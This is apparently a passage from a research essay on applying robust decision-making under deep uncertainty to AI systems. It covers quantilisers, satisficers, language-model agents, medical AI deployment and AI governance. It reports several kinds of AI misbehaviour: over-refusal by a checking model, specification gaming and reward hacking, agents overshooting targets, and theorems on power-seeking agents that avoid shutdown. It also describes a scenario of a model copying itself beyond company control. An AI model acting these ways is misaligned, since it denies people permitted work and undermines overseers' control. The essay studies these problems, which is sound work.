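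Suppose the town's engineers have drawn up 1,000 plans they might adopt, one of which has a hidden flaw that would cost $10 million. A program estimates how much each plan would save, and a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ chooses at random from the 100 plans with the highest estimates. If the choice were made at random from all 1,000 plans, the expected loss from the flaw would be $10,000. If the flaw makes that plan appear to save the most, a maximiser will choose it and lose $10 million. The quantiliser has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, so its expected loss is at most $100,000.

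The same limit holds for any hidden cost. Let $D(a)$ be the trusted distribution's probability for action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is a cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

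The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the baseline. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. A smaller $q$ raises scores on the proxy but weakens the guarantee.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantiliser's guarantee depends on hidden harm never being negative. Suppose the best-looking tenth of the engineers' plans each have a hidden harm of 900, and the rest each have a hidden benefit of 100. These average to zero over all the plans, but a quantiliser that picks only from the best-looking tenth always causes a harm of 900. When hidden harms and benefits can be any size, the only method with a guarantee is imitating the engineers without selecting among their plans.

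Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using people's recorded play as the trusted distribution. In each task, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent scored well on the proxy but did badly at the task itself. In one, the agent had to make a simulated robot hop, but the proxy rewarded forward lean, and the robot leaned over and fell. The quantilisers beat these agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

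Repeated choices weaken the limit quickly. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be without this selection. To keep the original limit, the agent has to rank whole plans instead of single steps, and there may be far too many plans to rank.

A bigger difficulty is finding a trustworthy distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, then asks where such heaps come from. A language model's ordinary answers are an obvious candidate. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the best score makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so this common technique already has a limit like the quantiliser's. But if the ordinary model cheats one time in five, a limit of ten times that rate would still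 allow it to cheat every time. In a newsletter discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, a commenter calls how to train a quantiliser an open problem.

### Caution about the objective itself

A designer who doubts the written reward could also have the system consider many possible rewards. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this, inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the true one, Bayes' rule gives

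$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \;\propto\; P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

The term $P(\tilde r \mid r^*)$ is high if the behaviour that $\tilde r$ produced in those situations would also have scored well under $r^*$. Many possible true rewards can meet this condition, and they may score behaviour differently in a situation that the designer never considered.

Suppose the town's engineers wrote a reward that counts only money saved, and tested it on a river without salmon. The program now has to manage a river that has them. The tests provide no evidence about how much salmon matter, so the program considers three candidate rewards:

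| Plan | Salmon do not matter | Salmon matter a little | Salmon matter a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast release, which kills the salmon | 100 | 50 | −100 |
| Slow release, which spares them | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A program that followed the written reward would choose the fast release, while one that used Wald's worst-case rule would choose the slow release and give up at most 20. This extends RDM's reasoning from uncertain futures to uncertain values, which the definition of deep uncertainty also includes.

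As with other worst-case rules, one absurd candidate under which any release is a disaster could stop the program from doing anything. Rewards also have no natural zero. Subtracting 300 from both entries in the first column does not change which plan scores higher under that candidate, but it reverses the program's choice, because the fast release's worst result becomes −200 and the slow release's −220. The designer therefore has to fix a common reference point, such as the result of leaving the river alone. The program will also fail to protect salmon if none of the candidates takes them into account.

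Carey connects this approach with quantilisers. If the true reward is the written one minus some hidden penalty, and that penalty is low on average when the experts act, the strategy with the best worst case over all such penalties is a quantiliser. Strict optimisation can therefore lead to choosing at random from the better options when the objective is uncertain.

### Whether a threshold makes an agent safer

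A maximiser can always gain from more money, computing power or time, whereas an agent that needs 10 units of water has no use for a thousand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives some theoretical support for not maximising. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are suitably limited, the same proxy can be useful.

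A threshold does not exclude extreme actions. An agent that must obtain at least 10 units of water can meet that target by draining a neighbouring town's reservoir, and it may even have a reason to do so. Suppose an ordinary plan has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, and seizing the neighbour's water raises this to 99.9 per cent. An agent that tries to be as sure as possible is maximising again, this time the probability of success. Robust satisficing has the same fault, because it favours whichever option meets the threshold in the widest range of futures. The designer could tell the agent that 99 per cent is enough. This removes the incentive to seize the water, but the agent could still choose that plan because it also meets the requirement.

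An agent that expects to fall short of its threshold can take reckless risks. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies of foraging in which animals tended to prefer unpredictable food sources when they expected to get less than they needed, and reliable ones when they expected to get enough. If the town's agent needs 60 and its safe plan yields 55, it may prefer a plan with a 20% chance of yielding 60 and an 80% chance of ruin. An agent that maximises expected value would choose the safe plan. An agent that can report that no acceptable plan exists, like the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, avoids this gamble.

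In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If a satisficer needs 10 units of water, a program that collects as much water as possible will easily supply them, and the satisficer's goal gives it no reason not to create one. A coding agent could do this just by writing a script that searches for the highest score. An upper limit on the acceptable result rules out some of these cases. A quantiliser would build a maximiser at most $1/q$ times as often as the people it imitates, but this bound is reassuring only if those people rarely build one.

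Earlier work by Turner showed that, for most reward functions, the best policy in certain environments keeps the agent alive and its options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that many other ways of choosing, including satisficing and quantilising, have the same tendency. Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. They assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in all six possible orders, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

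| Value of dying | Number of orders | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 6 | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer is certain to stay on in two of the six rankings and has an even chance of staying on in the other four. Staying on is more likely overall because it leads to two outcomes, while shutting down leads to only one. If staying on led to 500 outcomes and shutting down to one, and all of them were good enough, the satisficer would almost always stay on.

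This result is a serious problem for the idea that a threshold alone makes an agent safe, but it is weaker evidence that satisficers are dangerous. An agent that picked one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random would also survive 67 per cent of the time. The theorem gives every rearrangement of values equal weight, but designers do not choose goals that way, and Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents. For quantilisers, the proof also assumes that all outcomes are equally likely in the starting distribution. If instead the people a quantiliser imitates resist being replaced once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ resists at most once in 1,000. The theorem also does not cover an agent that uses explicit safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans, as Dima and colleagues suggest, because that agent's choice depends on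 more than the value of each outcome.

Lost performance may matter more to AI companies than any of these arguments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers agents that optimise less strongly, but does not expect the safety gained to justify the lost performance, because the restriction weakens all of an agent's planning, good and bad. It describes limiting how far ahead an agent plans as more promising. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues rewarded language-model agents for immediate results and an overseer's approval of each step, but not for later consequences. This prevented some forms of multi-step reward hacking. The designer can still optimise hard within each step, so the agent may lose less performance.

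### Whether language-model agents stop at enough

Most current agents are language models, and people give them their goals in words. A user can ask for a bounded result, but the agent may not keep to it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The four tasks were to keep a quantity close to a target while random events pushed it up or down, to do the same with two quantities, to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, and to divide effort evenly between two goals with diminishing returns. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each time, and saw a separate score for each measure after every step.

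Both models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to fail. In some runs they pushed a quantity far beyond its target, sometimes by increasing amounts, or pursued one goal and neglected the other. The scoring did not reward this. In the balancing tasks, each unit consumed earned 1 point, while a quantity 11 units above its target brought a penalty of 110 points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models were partly copying their own earlier actions, which took up more of the prompt as the run went on. They identified the patterns largely by reading the logs, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can fail in this way than of how often current agents do.

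Newer experiments look at when agents decide to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that search for information with tools, some of which keep failing, and found that the agents rarely acted on their own judgement that a source was useless. When the researchers told the agents their budget and doubled it from eight actions to sixteen, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth but got no more answers right. Telling one small model, Qwen3-8B, that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier but did not make it better at judging when to stop. On questions where the source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55 per cent of the time. Every model did better when the researchers enforced a stopping rule from outside than when it decided for itself.

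*Compiled Agency* (2026) reports something similar for stronger coding agents, which wrote programs to play games such as StarCraft II. How long an agent worked depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the game. Before stopping, most models ran one last test of a program they had not changed, often under conditions they had already tried. The exception was a model called Astra, which never stopped after failing its final tests and went back to edit the program each time. Astra behaved much more like one of Simon's satisficers than the other models, so a capable model can evidently learn to stop for a good reason.

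Engineers can also build the threshold into the software. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) describes Bartleby-1.2, a small model that checks the actions another agent proposes. It scores each action from 0 to 4 on several goals, such as security and speed. Each goal has an aspiration level and a lower floor. If no action meets every aspiration level, Bartleby-1.2 lowers the one that the operator has marked as most expendable. If every action falls below at least one floor, it refuses them all. For example, an agent that needs disk space might propose either wiping a live database or cracking the administrator's password. Bartleby-1.2 could refuse both, whereas a model that had to pick one would approve something destructive.

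Hegelich and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that developed the model, compared it with a similar model that had the same priorities in its prompt and could also refuse.

| Test | Bartleby-1.2 | Priorities in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 352 security tests | 83% | 78% |
| Adjusting when the operator's priorities change | 98% | 73% |
| Adjusting when a floor changes | 50% | 25% |
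| A separate set of 200 cases | 82% | 86% |

Bartleby-1.2 refused every proposal in all 80 tests where every option was unacceptable, but so did a plain model with an added option to refuse. The built-in thresholds helped mainly when the operator changed them. On a separate set of cases, Bartleby-1.2 scored only 52 per cent until the team corrected an error in the order of its inputs. In another group of tests, where refusal was the wrong answer, it refused 29 per cent of the time. An operator frustrated by such refusals will be tempted to lower the thresholds. The thresholds apply to the model's own predicted scores, so an action that it wrongly scores as safe still passes.

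## Using the full procedure to test, deploy and govern AI systems

Bartleby-1.2 borrows RDM's threshold and builds it into a model. RDM's developers designed the rest of the procedure for the people who choose a strategy, who in this case decide which AI system to use and when to stop using it. The four XLRM categories carry over to that decision fairly directly:

| Part of RDM | Counterpart for an AI system |
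|---|---|
| Exogenous uncertainties (X) | The conditions the system will meet: its users, their equipment, the data they enter, the skill of attackers |
| Policy levers (L) | Which model to use, when it raises an alarm, who checks its output, and when to retrain, replace or withdraw it |
| Relationships (R) | A simulator, or a set of labelled test cases, that gives each model's results under each condition |
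| Measures (M) | Several standards, such as errors, delays and extra work for staff |

For an AI system, a future is one set of deployment conditions, and a strategy is a model together with the rules for supervising it. These futures are described in terms that a doctor or an engineer can debate, unlike the statistical distances used in DRO.

### A hospital with three models to choose from

Suppose a hospital wants software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) warns that accuracy is not enough to show that a model is safe to use, because even a powerful model is of little use if its advice comes at the wrong time or creates too much work. The hospital therefore requires the software to find at least 87 per cent of collapsed lungs and to raise false alarms for no more than 10 per cent of other patients.

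Two conditions may change. Portable scanners, which give poorer images, take 20 per cent of the X-rays today, and 10 per cent of patients have scarred lungs, which can look like a collapse. These are invented figures for three models:

| Model | Collapsed lungs found today | Change per 10 extra points of portable scans | False alarms today | Change per 10 extra points of scarred patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
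| A | 93% | −3 | 5% | 0 |
| B | 91% | 0 | 6% | +2 |
| C | 90% | −1 | 7% | +1 |

Model A is the best on both measures today. The analysts then test all three models in 25 futures, in which portable scanners take 20 to 60 per cent of the X-rays and 10 to 50 per cent of the patients have scarring, both varied in steps of 10 points. A and B each meet both thresholds in 15 futures. C, the worst on both measures today, meets them in 16. A fails when portable scanners take at least half the X-rays, and B fails when at least 40 per cent of the patients have scarring.

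These descriptions suggest starting with A and switching to B once the portable share rises above 40 per cent, a strategy that passes in 21 futures. In the other four, both conditions are bad, and the hospital might withdraw the software and let radiologists read the X-rays alone. The portable share is a convenient signpost because the scanners' records show it every day, whereas counting the collapsed lungs a model missed may take weeks of follow-up. However, the hospital has to install and check B in advance and pay for two licences.

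### Finding the cases a model gets wrong

Few hospitals would know beforehand that portable scanners matter. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on a large public collection of X-rays. Overall, it scored a patient with the condition higher than one without it 87 per cent of the time. This rose to 94 per cent for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a collapsed lung, and fell to 77 per cent for those who had no drain. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The researchers found this because someone with medical training thought of drains and labelled them by hand.

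Other researchers have automated the search. Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) wrote a program called Domino, which groups the images that a model gets wrong and describes each group in words. They tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew which group the model failed on. Domino identified 36 per cent of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two-thirds of them, an engineer who runs such a search and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the model has no such failures.

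This work resembles scenario discovery, but Domino searches only recorded cases. An RDM analyst also simulates conditions that have never occurred and uses the results to revise the strategy. A hospital that ran the Patient Rule Induction Method on its own simulated futures would be using RDM directly.

Some newer work on AI models comes closer to that. *Where World Models Break* (2026) studies world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, and searches for ordinary inputs on which their predictions fail. It assesses whether a failure is real separately from how efficiently the search found it. To check whether a failure is real, testers change the input slightly, within valid limits, and run the model again with fresh random numbers. A model may miss one X-ray by bad luck, but if it also misses similar X-rays, the hospital has a reason to change its strategy.

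### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that models with nearly the same test score can perform differently under new conditions. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, the copies were about 76 per cent accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. The performance of models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

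D'Amour and colleagues recommended stress tests designed for each application. They did not use RDM, but their results support its approach to testing. A robust choice usually performs somewhat worse in the expected future, as it did in the lake study. But among copies that score the same on the ordinary test, the hospital can pick the one that performs most steadily under stress without lowering its score on that test. The hospital also has to test the exact copy it will use, and test again after each update, because retraining a model the same way can produce different weaknesses.

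### Monitoring after deployment

At least one hospital has withdrawn a model when conditions changed. Many American hospitals use a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the share of patients who set off its alarm rose from 9 to 21 per cent across 24 hospitals, according to Andrew Wong and colleagues. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the program off that April. RDM analysts plan contingent actions like this one, but an adaptive strategy would also have set the conditions for switching the program off in advance and tested possible replacements.

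Most monitoring software checks for drift, a statistically significant difference between incoming data and the training data, which may not affect a model's performance. Ali Kore and colleagues (2024) studied a model that reads chest X-rays and found that its measured performance hardly changed during the pandemic, although the images had clearly shifted. A hospital that replaced its model at every sign of drift would often do so unnecessarily, but waiting for performance to fall might mean acting too late. Scenario discovery could help by showing which changes in the data lead to failure, as it did with portable scanners in the example. Unless drift monitoring is linked to failures and to a prepared response, it resembles only the signpost in an adaptive strategy.

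### Scoring AI systems on several criteria

Guidance on choosing medical AI has adopted multi-criteria decision analysis independently of RDM. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* recommends it for deciding whether a tool suits a particular hospital. Local stakeholders choose the criteria, which may include patients' outcomes, cost, ease of use and ethical concerns. They score the tool on each criterion and combine the scores into one. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, applies the same approach earlier, while developers are still choosing between designs.

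*Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) used a method called TOPSIS to compare strategies for generating rules that pick out the cases a model is likely to get wrong. TOPSIS imagines an ideal option with the best value on every criterion and a worst option with the poorest. If $d^+$ is an option's distance from the ideal and $d^-$ its distance from the worst, its score is

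$$\frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

Performance had a weight of 0.6, and generalisability and stability had 0.2 each.

Including stability takes some account of robustness, but each option still gets a single score that depends on the weights. A hospital that scored the three X-ray models only on today's figures would choose A under any weights, because A leads on both measures. A's weakness appears only when the analysts vary the conditions, which none of these scoring methods requires.

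### When to allow self-driving cars

RAND researchers have completed an analysis of this kind for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who also worked on the Colorado River study, asked how safe the cars should be before governments allow them on the road. They compared policies that required the cars to be 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that their model covered 500 scenarios, which varied how the cars were introduced, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly they improved. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that allowing cars that were merely better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

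Crashes killed about 35,200 people in the United States in 2015. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, deploying them rather than waiting would save about 350 lives a year. Being on the road may also help the cars improve faster.

Waiting can save more lives only if an early start makes later cars less safe or less common, for instance because early crashes turn the public against them. The conclusion therefore depends on assumptions about how people would react. A single threshold for overall safety could also hide worse outcomes for some groups, such as pedestrians at night. Even so, Kalra and Groves tested fixed policies against many futures instead of forecasting one, so of these examples, their study comes closest to applying RDM directly to the release of an AI system.

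### Proposals for AI policy

Nobody has yet published a comparable analysis of how to govern the most advanced AI models, although several people have proposed one. The fullest outline is Max Reddel's two-part series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, written in 2023 for AI governance researchers. Reddel suggests building an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, regulators and users follow their own rules and respond to one another. Analysts would then search for good combinations of policies, such as transparency rules and funding for safety research, and test them across tens of thousands of futures, much as in many-objective RDM. Reddel sketches how this might work for fairness and for the risk of human extinction, but does not build either model.

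A reader of the first article, *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, objected that the choice of worst cases is arbitrary. Reddel agreed that the objection was justified, but replied that published methods and careful judgement can reduce the problem. The objection is more serious for AI than for water planning, because hydrologists roughly agree on what a drought is even when they disagree about how much rain will fall.

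Later proposals recommend parts of this programme. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that government agencies prepare for a range of AI futures, including very rapid progress, and that independent experts stress-test the models behind influential forecasts. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends simulating regulations before adopting them, to look for unintended consequences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping its long-term options open. Their strategic argument is close to Rosenhead's idea of robustness, but they do not count the options that each step leaves open.

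RAND has also run exercises in which people practise responding to an AI crisis. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions, each based on one of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per session. Like RDM, the exercises aim to prepare for the future rather than predict it, and players may respond in ways no modeller would have thought to program. But nine scenarios cannot show how often a policy fails or which combination of conditions makes it fail.

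Lempert makes a general case for using DMDU in times of rapid change such as the "Great Acceleration", the period of about 75 years in which human activity and its effects on the planet have grown at an unprecedented rate. Lempert thinks that some transformation of society is now inevitable and is sure to surprise experts and decision makers, so they need methods that allow for surprise. This argument applies to AI as much as to other fast changes. It is a reason to try DMDU there, but it doesn't show that DMDU would work.

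### Plans that depend on other people's plans

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) uses RDM's reasoning to criticise leading AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards, and Mengesha considers these triggers effective. But each company's triggers cover only its own models, and the policies concentrate on preventing harm. They contain little about what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed, for example if a model copied itself outside the company's control but could not improve itself further.

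Suppose a company plans to shut down a stolen model as soon as a cloud provider confirms where it is running, and the provider plans to investigate as soon as the company reports a theft. The company won't report the theft until it has confirmation, so neither acts, even though each plan looks sensible when its author tests it alone.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to expose such gaps. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and they might forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. A minimal version needs only some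 scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations could file plans they have no intention or capacity to carry out, and that a complete set of filings could create false confidence. Companies also have a reason to keep their triggers vague, since precise ones limit what their managers can do later. The paper includes no simulations, but an RDM analyst could treat the filed plans as strategies, simulate them together across thousands of variations of the scenarios, and report the conditions in which nobody responds in time.

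Publishing such results might not be enough to make people cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contributed money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know exactly where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate. An analysis that only stressed how uncertain the danger point is could have the same effect, so there is good reason to show participants each other's plans as well.

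### Obstacles to using the whole procedure

The results for the imaginary hospital came from a formula. A real hospital could get similar results from its archive by testing a model separately on scans from fixed and portable scanners, then combining the two rates in different proportions. Model A finds 99 per cent of collapsed lungs on fixed scanners and 69 per cent on portable ones, which gives 93 per cent at today's mix and 84 per cent if half the scans are portable. This method works only while those two rates stay the same. If the hospital buys a new brand of scanner, the archive cannot show how A will perform on it.

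AI agents that browse websites or negotiate with people are harder still to simulate, because people respond to what the agents do. Language models can play those people, and *WhatIf* (2026) presents a system in which policy makers steer such a simulation together while it runs. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) argues for using such simulations in the exploratory way Bankes described. But exploration needs a way to reject bad models. Robalino and Lempert, for example, discarded every future that did not reproduce the energy markets of 1995. Analysts have much less history to check a simulated AI crisis against, so they have to keep many futures that may be unrealistic.

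The number of conditions is another difficulty, as it is in any large RDM study. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes a way to run fewer simulations, which is to train a fast statistical model on those already run, use it to predict the results of many more, and apply the Patient Rule Induction Method to the predictions. This cut the number of simulations needed by 75 per cent on average. The reduction applies only to conditions someone has already listed, and nobody can list all the ways people might phrase a request to a chatbot.

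AI systems also change the conditions they operate in. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this using the records of 130,000 critical-care admissions. A model predicts which patients will probably die, doctors treat those patients more actively, and some survive. The new records then contain patients who looked very ill but lived, and a model retrained on them learns to classify such patients as low-risk. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, its ability to identify patients who are not in danger, fell by between 9 and 39 per cent. Retraining is the usual response to drift, so a hospital needs to test it like any other action. In RDM's terms, patient records are no longer an exogenous uncertainty, and the analysts have to include the doctors' reactions in the relationships.

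Finally, deliberation takes time. The Colorado River study took about two years, while AI companies release new models every few months. Language models can speed up the modelling, as Pei and colleagues found, and the parties can reuse their futures, measures and thresholds whenever a new model appears. If the supplier of model A released a new version, the hospital could test it in the same 25 futures in a day, but it would still need to meet to decide whether finding 87 per cent of collapsed lungs is good enough once another model can find 97 per cent.
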